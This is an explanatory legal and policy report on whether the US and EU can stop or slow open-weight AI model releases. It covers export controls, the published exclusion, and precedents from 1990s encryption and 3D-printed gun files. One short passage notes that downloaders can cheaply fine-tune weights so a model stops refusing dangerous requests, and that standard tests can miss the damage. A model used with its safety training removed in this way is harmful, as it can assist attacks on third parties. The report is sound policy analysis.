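# Whether a government can stop or slow the release of open-weight AI models, and what that would do to safety and competition

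## Open-weight models and the powers a government could use

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the architecture, the plan of how these numbers connect, together make up the whole working model. Anyone with the model's file and enough computing power can run it without the developer's permission or knowledge.

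The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers only hosted access, which means customers use a website, an app or a programming interface (API) to send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their leading models this way. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published weights.

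"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases described as open include the weights but leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters to a government worried about misuse, because the weights alone are enough to repurpose the model.

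The case for stopping a release rests on misuse, since a model that helps a moderately skilled person break into computers or make a pathogen will help anyone who downloads it. The case against is that some researchers, small companies and armed forces want models they can inspect and run themselves. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, an older brief from a Washington think tank, judged that the risks and benefits had not been fully weighed. Whether a government could stop a release is a separate question that depends on where the file is and which laws apply to the people holding it.

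### What publishing the weights changes

With hosted access, every request passes through machines that the developer or its cloud supplier controls, so the developer can keep logs, refuse requests, close accounts, fix faults or switch the model off. On 12 June 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from every customer in the world within hours of receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

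Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once it is published, because people can copy the weights and pass them on indefinitely. Özcan and colleagues write that such models "come with no undo button". Developers also do not see what people do with the weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that monitoring is difficult after release and asks developers to focus on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

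Users who hold the weights can change those safeguards. At little cost, they can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of new examples) so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something else, and standard tests often missed the damage. Licence terms are a weak substitute for technical control. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

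### One release, stage by stage

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The public knew about the model for eleven days before it had the weights. Suppose an American company left the same gap between announcement and release.

During training, the weights are on machines that the company owns or rents, and few people can copy them. A government can give the company orders and put pressure on the suppliers of chips and computing power. Under US export law, the US government can forbid the company to share the weights with employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein warns that such an order could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government.

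Next, a handful of executives decide whether to publish. This is the last moment when an order to one company covers every copy, unless one has been stolen, so a government that wants a halt rather than a delay has to act by then. It also has to know the release is coming, which is one reason to review models in advance.

The developer then uploads the files to a repository. Most developers use Hugging Face, a site that hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025. A government with authority over the repository could order it to refuse the files or take them down. The developer could still post them on its own website or in a repository in another country, unless the order also bound the developer.

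Once a model's files are online, other people download them and post copies, known as mirrors. A government then has to find each holder and name them in an order, and many holders live in other countries.

Cloud companies also download the model and rent out access to it, which matters because the largest models need hardware that few individuals own. These firms are large, few and easy to find. A government can forbid firms in its jurisdiction to serve the model, or refuse to do business with any firm that does. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Cloud hosting looks like one. Such an order makes the model less convenient to use, but anyone with suitable machines can still run it.

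The remaining option is to punish users for what they do with the model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Such prosecutions come after the harm and require a defendant whom the government can bring to court.

### How US export control works

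Export controls legally require a licence before listed goods, software or technology can be sent to foreign countries or persons. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) governs exports of commercial products with possible military uses. Under its *Authority of the President* section in the U.S. Code, the President "shall control" the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

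According to *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made items that contain American parts or depend on American technology. An item subject to the EAR needs a licence only if an entry on the Commerce Control List or a restriction on a particular destination, recipient or use requires one. Cremean (2025) stresses in *AI Export Controls* that restrictions on recipients and uses apply even to US-origin items that appear on no list, so BIS can act on a technology without listing it first.

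Section 734.13 defines an export to include a shipment or transmission out of the country "in any manner". It also includes a "deemed export", which is the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. A deemed export counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so giving a controlled file to a Chinese engineer in California can require the same licence as sending it to Shanghai. Releasing object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, to a foreign national inside the United States is not a deemed export.

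Weights are neither source code nor an ordinary program, but both legal commentaries on the June letter think export-control rules cover them. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself, and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release. Hosted access fits less well because a customer who types a question never receives the weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend the controls to such use. On these definitions alone, an open-weight release would be easier to restrict than hosted access, because the file itself crosses the border.

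Under ECRA, the executive branch can do a good deal without going back to Congress. BIS can add technologies to the control list by regulation, and the act also allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. The executive branch also has two quicker tools that it can apply to individual companies.

An is-informed letter is a notice from BIS telling a company that a specific export now needs a licence. It takes effect immediately, without a draft rule or public comment. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before Commerce sent one to Anthropic in June 2026. That letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to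 Advanced AI Models* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Officials can use such a letter to act within the eleven days between Kimi K3's announcement and its release.

Exporters need a licence to supply items subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to foreign organisations on the Entity List. Listing a Chinese laboratory can cut it off from American chips and software, but does not prohibit it from publishing its own models. The list also does little to keep American open-weight models from listed organisations, because freely published software is normally not subject to the EAR.

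The act does set some conditions. Under the U.S. Code, the President must seek the cooperation of other governments, and for emerging technologies BIS must weigh whether foreigners are developing the same thing, how a control would affect development in the United States, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. Cremean, writing before the Anthropic order, concluded that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, which explained why agencies had imposed so few. But Cremean also argues that courts tend to defer to the agencies on exports, so the conditions may restrain a hurried administration less than a careful one.

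### The exclusion for published material

The largest obstacle to using export control against an open-weight release is the published exclusion in section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under this exclusion, unclassified technology or software falls outside export control once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online edition of the rule, gives examples such as open subscriptions, public libraries, conferences, and posting on websites that anyone can visit. An ordinary open-weight release closely resembles the last of these. A developer whose licence forbade users to pass the file on might lose the exclusion. It is less clear that terms restricting only use, such as a ban on military purposes, would have the same effect.

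Export law controls transfers to foreigners and ordinarily stops applying once something is available to everyone. An American company that sends controlled weights privately to a laboratory in Shanghai needs a licence. If it posts the same file on a public website, where anyone can download it, including that laboratory, the file is ordinarily no longer subject to the Export Administration Regulations. The Harvard Law Review essay traces this exclusion to First Amendment values of free access to information, so the gap is partly deliberate.

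BIS might try to act earlier by requiring a licence for the upload itself, while the weights are still private and subject to the EAR. It is unclear whether the general rules allow this. For encryption software, BIS settled the question with section 734.17, which treats making the program available online to people abroad as an export unless the person posting it takes precautions against unauthorised transfer. No similar provision covers software in general. A developer that had received an is-informed letter could argue that publishing the weights takes them outside the regulations, and BIS could reply that the upload was an unlicensed export before the weights became public. Few companies would want to argue this in court with their own staff as defendants.

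The exclusion is a regulation, though, so BIS can narrow it. It already has two exceptions, for some published encryption software and for files posted online that are ready to feed into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm. BIS could add a third, for the weights of models above some level of capability, without a new statute, but it would have to survive a free-speech challenge.

Under a narrower exclusion, a developer who wanted to give weights to Americans but not to foreigners would have to check who each downloader was, and the first American to repost the file would defeat the check. Just Security also objects that identity checks would destroy the core of open access and do little about misuse in the United States. A licence requirement for foreign access would in practice ban open publication to anyone, which is a much broader restriction for an agency to defend under a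 law about exports.

### Powers outside export law

Other powers aren't subject to the published exclusion, but each has its own limits. The table compares the four American powers with the European Commission's power under the EU's AI Act.

| Power | Whom it binds | Does it reach publication? | How quickly can it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency economic powers (IEEPA) | People and companies under US jurisdiction, in their dealings with foreign parties or foreign-owned property | Poorly: the statute exempts "informational materials" | Fast once the President has declared an emergency, but with no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter |
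| Rules on foreign information technology supply chains (ICTS) | People in the United States who buy or use technology linked to a foreign adversary | Not for an American developer; they might restrict American use or hosting of a foreign model | Slower: officials must first identify a foreign adversary and a risk |
| Government purchasing | Agencies, their suppliers and companies that want to become suppliers | Only through the threat of lost business | Quickly for one agency or one company |
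| Voluntary review backed by pressure | Nobody in law; in practice, leading US developers | Not at present for US open-weight models | A request can go out the same day; the review lasts up to 30 days |
| Commission power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (AI Act, Article 93) | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Yes, including free downloads in the course of a commercial activity, but only within the EU | In force since 2 August 2026; dialogue with the provider normally comes first |

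The emergency powers and the supply-chain rules suit foreign threats better than domestic publishers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis of most US sanctions, and the Treasury has used it to stop American firms supplying certain cloud services to Russia. The supply-chain rules go back to a 2019 order about foreign equipment in American networks. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, both are an even weaker basis for the Anthropic order than export law was, because IEEPA exempts information and the supply-chain order deals with imports. The supply-chain rules fit a Chinese open-weight model better, but even then the US government could regulate only the model's American users and hosts, not its upload.

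The government's purchasing power gives it more leverage over companies with more government business to lose. A developer that sells nothing to the government can ignore the threat of being blacklisted. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, and MeriTalk, summarising a study by Congress's research service, reported concern that blacklisting an American company in this way would discourage investors and reduce competition. The Pentagon, the largest buyer in the government, may also be reluctant to use its purchasing power against open models because, as CSIS notes, it could run them on its own machines and hire a different contractor to maintain them.

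Voluntary review has come closest to a standing system. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

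So far, AI developers have had reasons not to decline the government's requests. A CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), described officials deciding which organisations could use new models and said the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system whose terms the administration had still not published in October.

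The framework that the White House showed to companies on 4 August exempts open-weight models for now, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models", 2026) that the review covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, and that open models could come under review later if their abilities jump. The framework therefore leaves out the one kind of release the government cannot reverse, although officials could still contact developers informally.

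The European power is the only one of the five that explicitly includes withdrawal and recall. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The definition in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated text of the act, covers supply on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A company that gives weights away to win customers for its hosted service would seem to be covered, but a university group or a hobbyist might not be.

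A request under Article 93 is backed by fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover. The article makes dialogue with the provider optional, so on paper the European Commission could move fast. But the Commission's guidance describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases that dialogue does not settle. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) likewise lists recall as a step for serious cases. Staffing may slow enforcement further. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding that the office's planned staff and budget look inadequate, and a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

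Recall is also hard to apply to a file. When an owner returns a recalled car, it is off the road. A provider of weights can delete its own copy and stop offering downloads in the EU, but Article 93 applies to providers and gives the Commission no power over people who already have the file.

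## Export controls on encryption software, 1991–2000

For most of the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption software from leaving the country. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. US intelligence agencies depended on intercepting foreign messages, and officials feared that widely available strong encryption would make it harder to listen to foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers. The State Department put encryption software on the US Munitions List, along with tanks, body armour and radar, so anyone exporting it needed a licence under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote in *Author's preface to the book* (1995) that such licences were hard to get for any encryption the government could not easily break.

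### PGP and the printed book

Zimmermann's Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) was a free program for encrypting email. He hurried to finish it in 1991 because a crime bill before the Senate urged makers of communications systems to give the government a way to read their users' messages. In *PRZ Marks PGP's 10th Anniversary* (2001), Zimmermann recalled sending the first version to two friends that June. One posted it to Peacenet, a network that political activists used worldwide. The other uploaded it to a Usenet newsgroup, a public discussion board, and marked the post "US only" at Zimmermann's request.

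The label relied on strangers to comply voluntarily, and PGP spread abroad anyway. Within a few years it was the most widely used email encryption software in the world, and volunteers in several countries had rewritten nearly all of the original code.

Federal prosecutors in California spent three years investigating whether the Usenet post had broken export law. In January 1996 they closed the case without charging anyone and gave no reason. Zimmermann's lead defence lawyer, Dubois (1996), guessed in *News Release* that Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or that the government might not have wanted to risk a court finding either that posting software on an American site was not an export or that the export law was unconstitutional. The prosecutor, William Keane, warned against concluding that "the Internet is now free for export", in a newspaper comment that McCullagh (1996) passed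 on to a mailing list in *Zimmermann case is dropped*.

The investigation affected people even though no one was charged. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) wrote that he had wanted human rights groups abroad to use PGP but could not say so at the time, because saying so would have helped a prosecutor prove intent. He also omitted Hal Finney, an American volunteer, from the 1995 preface to keep him out of trouble. But the case made PGP famous, and Zimmermann thought the publicity helped it spread.

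There was also a legal way around the controls, because the State Department did not restrict printed books, even those full of source code, the form of a program that people write and read. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a scannable book in 1995. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that in 1997 activists bought a printed edition of a later version, 12 volumes and 6,000 pages long, and took it to Norway to scan. Volunteers turned the pages back into a working program that people outside the United States could use without anyone exporting a controlled file.

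### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Philip Karn, an engineer, set out to show how odd it was to treat printed code differently from code on a disk. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code for several strong ciphers. Within three weeks the department said he could. Karn then asked about a floppy disk holding the same code, and the department classed it as a defence article.

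Karn sued and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government put on the Munitions List. Karn could still bring constitutional claims, so Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected the code. He found that the government was regulating the disk for what it could do, not for any idea it expressed, so he applied a more lenient test, which the rule passed because it served an important interest and was narrow enough. He also found it rational to treat the book differently, since typing or scanning the code took more time and effort than using the disk.

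Karn had argued that the controls were pointless because the same ciphers were already available abroad. Richey refused to consider this, calling it a disagreement with the President's foreign policy. A government could therefore win in court even if its control achieved very little.

An appeals court sent the case back to the lower court in 1997 after responsibility for encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, which also refused to let the disk be exported. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn (2000) reported that he let the court dismiss the suit as moot once new rules allowed the code to be exported. By then the code had been on foreign websites for years.

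Daniel Bernstein fared better in his case. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code took up fewer than four printed pages. He meant it partly as a political joke about the government's rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short string that is hard to reverse. Snuffle showed how to build encryption out of a hash function. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of instructions in English and the academic paper, but later dropped its claim that the paper needed one.

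Bernstein sued in 1995 and won in the district court. The government appealed, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the export rules were a prior restraint, meaning that authors needed permission before publishing. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They were supposed to decide within 90 days, but the deadline did not apply to applications they referred to the President, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

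The majority called its holding narrow. It did not decide that all software is expressive, and it left open the status of object code. It also noted that the government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country, a danger that might have justified a restraint. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he saw encryption code as mainly a tool. He wrote that most people who download it want to keep their messages private and have no interest in discussing the code, and that only a few could read it.

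The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the district court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them, and the judge then dismissed the suit without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. She said Bernstein could return if the government made "a concrete threat of enforcement", according to his *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003).

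Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. A district court rejected his challenge, but in April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

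The Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech, but it did not decide whether Junger could publish his. It said that national security can outweigh free speech and that judges should consider what a program does when weighing the government's reasons. But it also said the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". That test is harder for the government to meet than the one Richey applied to Karn's disk, under which it did not matter whether the software was available abroad. The Sixth Circuit did not apply the test itself but sent the case back for the lower court to consider under the new rules, so the decision left open how far the government could regulate source code.

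### From the Munitions List to the 2000 rules

During these cases, officials argued with software companies about key length. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. From 1992 the government quickly approved exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, so American companies commonly sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad.

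In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and from ITAR to the EAR. This took encryption off the Munitions List, but unlike other commercial software, it did not qualify for the exclusions for published software and software already available abroad. The Commerce Department also began to treat posting encryption software on an open website as an export, which settled for future cases the question the PGP investigation had left open. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, which would give the authorities a way to obtain users' keys.

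The next step came through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among several dozen countries to control similar lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. In December 1998 its members agreed to free encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits and mass-market products of up to 64 bits, along with 512-bit systems for exchanging keys. These limits were already out of date. Researchers had built a machine that broke a 56-bit key in under three days that July, and another team broke a 512-bit key of the kind used for exchanging other keys the following August. (The two sorts of key rely on different mathematics, so a 512-bit key of the second sort is far weaker than its length suggests.)

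The January 2000 rules largely stopped restricting encryption exports by key length. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could export encryption of any strength to individuals and businesses abroad, and retail products to foreign governments as well. Many products still needed a technical review before export. Sanctions remained on a few countries, which USIA (2000), a US government news service for foreign audiences, listed as Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Sudan, Syria and North Korea. Foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption in the United States.

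For public source code, the Commerce Department replaced the licence with a notification. Anyone could post encryption source code on an open website after emailing the government a copy or the web address. There was no waiting period, and officials had no chance to refuse. Posting the code did not count as knowingly sending it to a sanctioned country merely because someone there might download it. Bernstein still objected to having to write to the government about his research, and the government's lawyer told the court in 2002 that officials did not want an email every time collaborating researchers changed an algorithm.

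The remaining controls mostly mean paperwork for companies. Sellers of encryption products may still have to classify them, file reports or submit to a review, and sales to some governments and sanctioned countries need a licence. Since 2021, people who publish encryption source code have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography, meaning methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or published. Once the code is published and any required notice is given, it falls outside the EAR, as does the matching object code if that is also public.

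Wassenaar is more favourable to publishers. A general note to its lists exempts software "in the public domain", a test much like the EAR's published exclusion, and a similar note exempts technology. Copyright alone does not disqualify software. The software note also covers encryption, so the American controls of the 1990s on free source code were stricter than the arrangement required. The two notes would make it awkward to control published weights through Wassenaar, whether weights count as software or as technology. The members decide by consensus, and each applies the lists through its own law. The United States could act alone, as it did with encryption, but developers in other member countries could keep publishing.

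### What the controls achieved

The controls had much more effect on companies than on people giving software away. A company with customers abroad could lose sales, and its executives could be prosecuted. Most such companies sold weakened products overseas, according to a former executive quoted in Financial Cryptography (2008). That executive's own company, C2Net, instead hired a team outside the United States to write strong encryption, so the controls moved some of the work abroad.

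The export controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption to ordinary users. PGP was free to anyone who looked for it, but most people used the encryption that came with their browser, which for foreign customers in the mid-1990s often had a 40-bit key. In Karn's case, Judge Richey wrote that foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from without the controls. Nobody has a good measure of how much the controls helped American intelligence. The government's most important targets had the most reason to look for stronger encryption than the default, and it was not hard to find after 1991.

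The weakened products also left security holes long after the controls ended. Many web servers kept accepting weak export-grade keys to stay compatible with old software. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which an attacker intercepting the connection between a browser and a server could make them use a 512-bit key, break it and read the traffic. Americans were exposed as well, though the rules had never required weak encryption inside the United States.

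The controls also hindered researchers. Bernstein's evidence included statements from Junger, who had held back work for fear of breaking the rules, and from a programmer whom the government had found in violation for posting an encryption program. The Ninth Circuit also cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which software companies complained that they avoided criticising the system because they depended on the officials who ran it.

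### Why the government gave way

Zimmermann credits the government's retreat to activism and PGP. The lawsuits influenced the timing and some of the wording. Clinton moved encryption export controls to the Commerce Department shortly before the district court struck down the ITAR rules, and the White House announced the final liberalisation in September 1999, four months after Bernstein won on appeal. Under the notification rule, Karn got almost exactly what he had asked for. In a comment published by LinuxSecurity, Junger complained that the government got such cases dismissed by saying it did not intend to enforce the law as written. By changing the rules for source code, the government also avoided a final ruling that might have limited its other export controls.

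But fear of losing in court can't explain most of the January 2000 rules. None of the three plaintiffs was asking for permission to sell retail software to foreign governments, and the government had won in Karn's case and in the first round of Junger's. The largest concessions went to companies that sold encryption or built it into other products. The National Association of Manufacturers and a coalition of Silicon Valley software companies had both supported Bernstein, so business opposition was well organised by then. Later in 2000 the government also dropped a 30-day waiting period for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, most of them rich markets where American firms had competitors.

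Foreign supply made the lost sales hard to justify. If American companies had been the only source of strong encryption, a ban would have cost them money but kept the product from foreign buyers. Once those buyers could get it from a foreign company or download PGP for free, the ban cost American companies about as much but did much less to keep encryption from foreign buyers. Lost sales and foreign supply together seem to best explain how far the government retreated, while the lawsuits seem to explain why it freed public source code so completely. Muffett's *The PGPi scanning project* quotes the cryptographer Ian Grigg's less triumphant view that the government made "a tactical withdrawal" from a position it could not hold.

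### How far the comparison with weights holds

People who doubt that a government can control open-weight models often point to PGP, and the comparison holds for the period after release. PGP could not be recalled after a single upload, and neither could a model's weights. A "US only" label would work no better on a model than it did on PGP on Usenet. Foreign supply is also a problem, as it was for encryption, because Chinese companies publish capable models and an order to an American developer does not bind them.

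The comparison with open-weight AI models is much weaker before release. Bernstein was a student when he wrote Snuffle, and Zimmermann wrote PGP with no funding, so the government could not have known whom to watch. Training a leading AI model takes a large company, a lot of money and thousands of specialised chips, so officials can name nearly every developer who might publish one next year. Like the software companies of the 1990s, these developers also have staff, investors and customers to protect. Those companies mostly complied with the encryption controls even while they lobbied against them.

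An AI model that a government had stopped would also be harder to replace than an encryption program. Any competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published description of the method. Robert Morris, who had worked at the National Security Agency, told Zimmermann in 2004 that when PGP appeared, the agency worried most that its source code would teach many people how to write their own. A published description of an AI model does not give readers the means to train one. Stopping one release could therefore delay a capability until the next willing developer catches up, which depends on how many there are and how far behind they are.

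People also can't read weights the way a programmer can read Snuffle's source code, because looking through billions of numbers reveals little about a model. That weakens the free-speech argument that worked for Bernstein and Junger, which relied on programmers using source code to explain ideas to one another. Weights are also too large to export as a printed book, as PGP's source code was. PGP took 6,000 pages, while a model with a trillion parameters would take 800 million, assuming four characters per parameter and 5,000 characters per page.

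The encryption controls also differed in purpose from controls on AI models, because they were meant to preserve the government's access to messages. Encryption protected the people who used it. When strong encryption became common, banks and shops became more secure, and intelligence agencies had to find other methods. A model that helps people break into computers could harm others who never chose to use it, so a government might accept greater drawbacks for a shorter delay than it did with encryption. The delay would still have to be long enough to be useful, for example to fix the software that the model could attack.

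## The controls on files for 3D-printed guns

The US government tried to use export law to keep instructions for making guns on a 3D printer off the open internet, as it had earlier with encryption software. The printer follows a computer file to build an object in layers, usually of plastic. With the right file, almost anyone can make a working pistol that has no serial number for police to trace. The dispute over these files has lasted more than a decade and led BIS to write section 734.7(c) of the EAR, the exception for gun files, which BIS could copy for model weights.

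### The Liberator files and the State Department's letter

Defense Distributed, a Texas group run by the gun rights activist Cody Wilson, began posting free gun files in late 2012. They included parts for the AR-15 rifle and the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made mostly of plastic. On 8 May 2013 the State Department sent the group a letter saying it might have exported technical data on the US Munitions List without permission. The letter told the group to take the files down while officials reviewed them, and Defense Distributed complied. Deliberate violations of the export rules carried up to twenty years in prison.

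By then many people had copies. The usual figure is about 100,000 downloads, but a federal appeals judge, Edith Jones, later wrote that people had downloaded the files "hundreds of thousands of times". Sites such as The Pirate Bay kept sharing them.

Under its own rules, the State Department should have classified the files within 45 days, but it took nearly two years. Lawfare reports that the department found six of the original files, and several new ones, subject to control. According to Edith Jones, the department had never before enforced the arms export rules against files posted online.

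Those rules excluded information in the public domain, much as the EAR excludes published information. The State Department argued that the exclusion covered only information that was already public, so anyone publishing technical data for the first time needed approval.

### The lawsuits, 2015–2021

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation, sued in 2015. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let them post files while the case continued. The district court refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal by two votes to one.

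Judge Eugene Davis, writing for the majority in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), compared what each side would lose if an early decision turned out to be wrong. If the court wrongly refused an injunction, the government would violate Defense Distributed's rights only for a time, whereas files posted under a wrongly granted injunction "would remain online essentially forever". The group objected that its old files were already on The Pirate Bay, but Davis replied that it also planned to post many new ones. The government could make the same argument about model weights, because nobody can recall them after release either.

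The majority did not decide whether gun files are protected speech or whether posting them is an export. Judge Edith Jones dissented, accusing the majority of using "a rote incantation of national security" to overlook a threat to free speech. By then, Defense Distributed had posted no new files for more than three years because of a letter from the State Department, but the department could do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

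In April 2018 the government asked the district court to dismiss the case, arguing that printable guns threatened world peace, but it settled later that month. According to Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019), the State Department agreed to change the Munitions List temporarily so that the group could distribute its files, and to send it a letter authorising publication. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued after the department published the change. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the change that summer and struck it down in November 2019. Export law still allowed the group to supply Americans, and from August to November 2018 it mailed them the files on USB drives and memory cards.

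Meanwhile, the government was moving most non-military guns, and the files for making them, from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. Commerce's first proposal, in May 2018, had no special rule for gun files, so the exclusion for published information would have exempted any file posted on a public website. After many people objected in public comments, Commerce added section 734.7(c) to the final rule in January 2020. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued the same day.

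In *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2020), Judge Richard Jones stopped the transfer of the files that March, mainly because of how BIS had added the new clause. A Ninth Circuit panel reversed his decision in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021). Judge Ryan Nelson held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing either department's rule. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal rule as badly reasoned or improperly adopted. Judge Robert Whaley, dissenting, objected that the new system would escape proper oversight. The Commerce Department took control of the files on 26 May 2021, according to the Federal Register (2021).

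The Ninth Circuit's ruling would help BIS defend a similar clause for model weights. BIS added the gun clause to a final rule without proposing it first, and the states could not get a court to overturn it on that ground. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters. A developer there that challenged the clause for weights would probably have to rely on a constitutional claim, such as free speech.

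### How section 734.7(c) works

Paragraph (c) of section 734.7 takes certain gun files out of the published exclusion. It applies to a file that meets three conditions:

- The file is for producing a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver, the part that US law treats as the gun itself.
- Someone has made it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format, such as AMF or G-code.
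- It is ready to go into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled milling machine or similar equipment.

Neither a printed drawing of a gun nor a file for a magazine alone meets these conditions. When BIS issued the rule, it added that people could still freely communicate ideas about the software and technology. The states thought the clause was too narrow. In *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, the gun control group Everytown adopted the states' argument that moving the files to Commerce "would effectively deregulate" them.

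BIS interprets "ready" broadly, however. According to its *FAQs Commerce Category I-III Firearms Rule* (2021), the clause also covers a design file that a program can turn into machine instructions with little or no further work by the user. Otherwise a publisher could avoid the control by posting the design file instead of the instructions.

Someone who is unsure about a file can ask BIS to classify it. If the file meets the conditions, they need a licence before posting it, and none of the EAR's standing licence exceptions applies. BIS has a policy of denying these applications, according to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate, BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021), so they are unlikely to get a licence, and in practice the clause bans open publication.

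To post a file without a licence, a person must know that everyone downloading it is a US or Canadian national and is in one of those two countries, because BIS presumes that putting a file on the internet releases it to the whole world. The same rules apply to people who repost a file, and to files that were already online when the Commerce Department took over in May 2021. Breaking them can bring up to twenty years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation.

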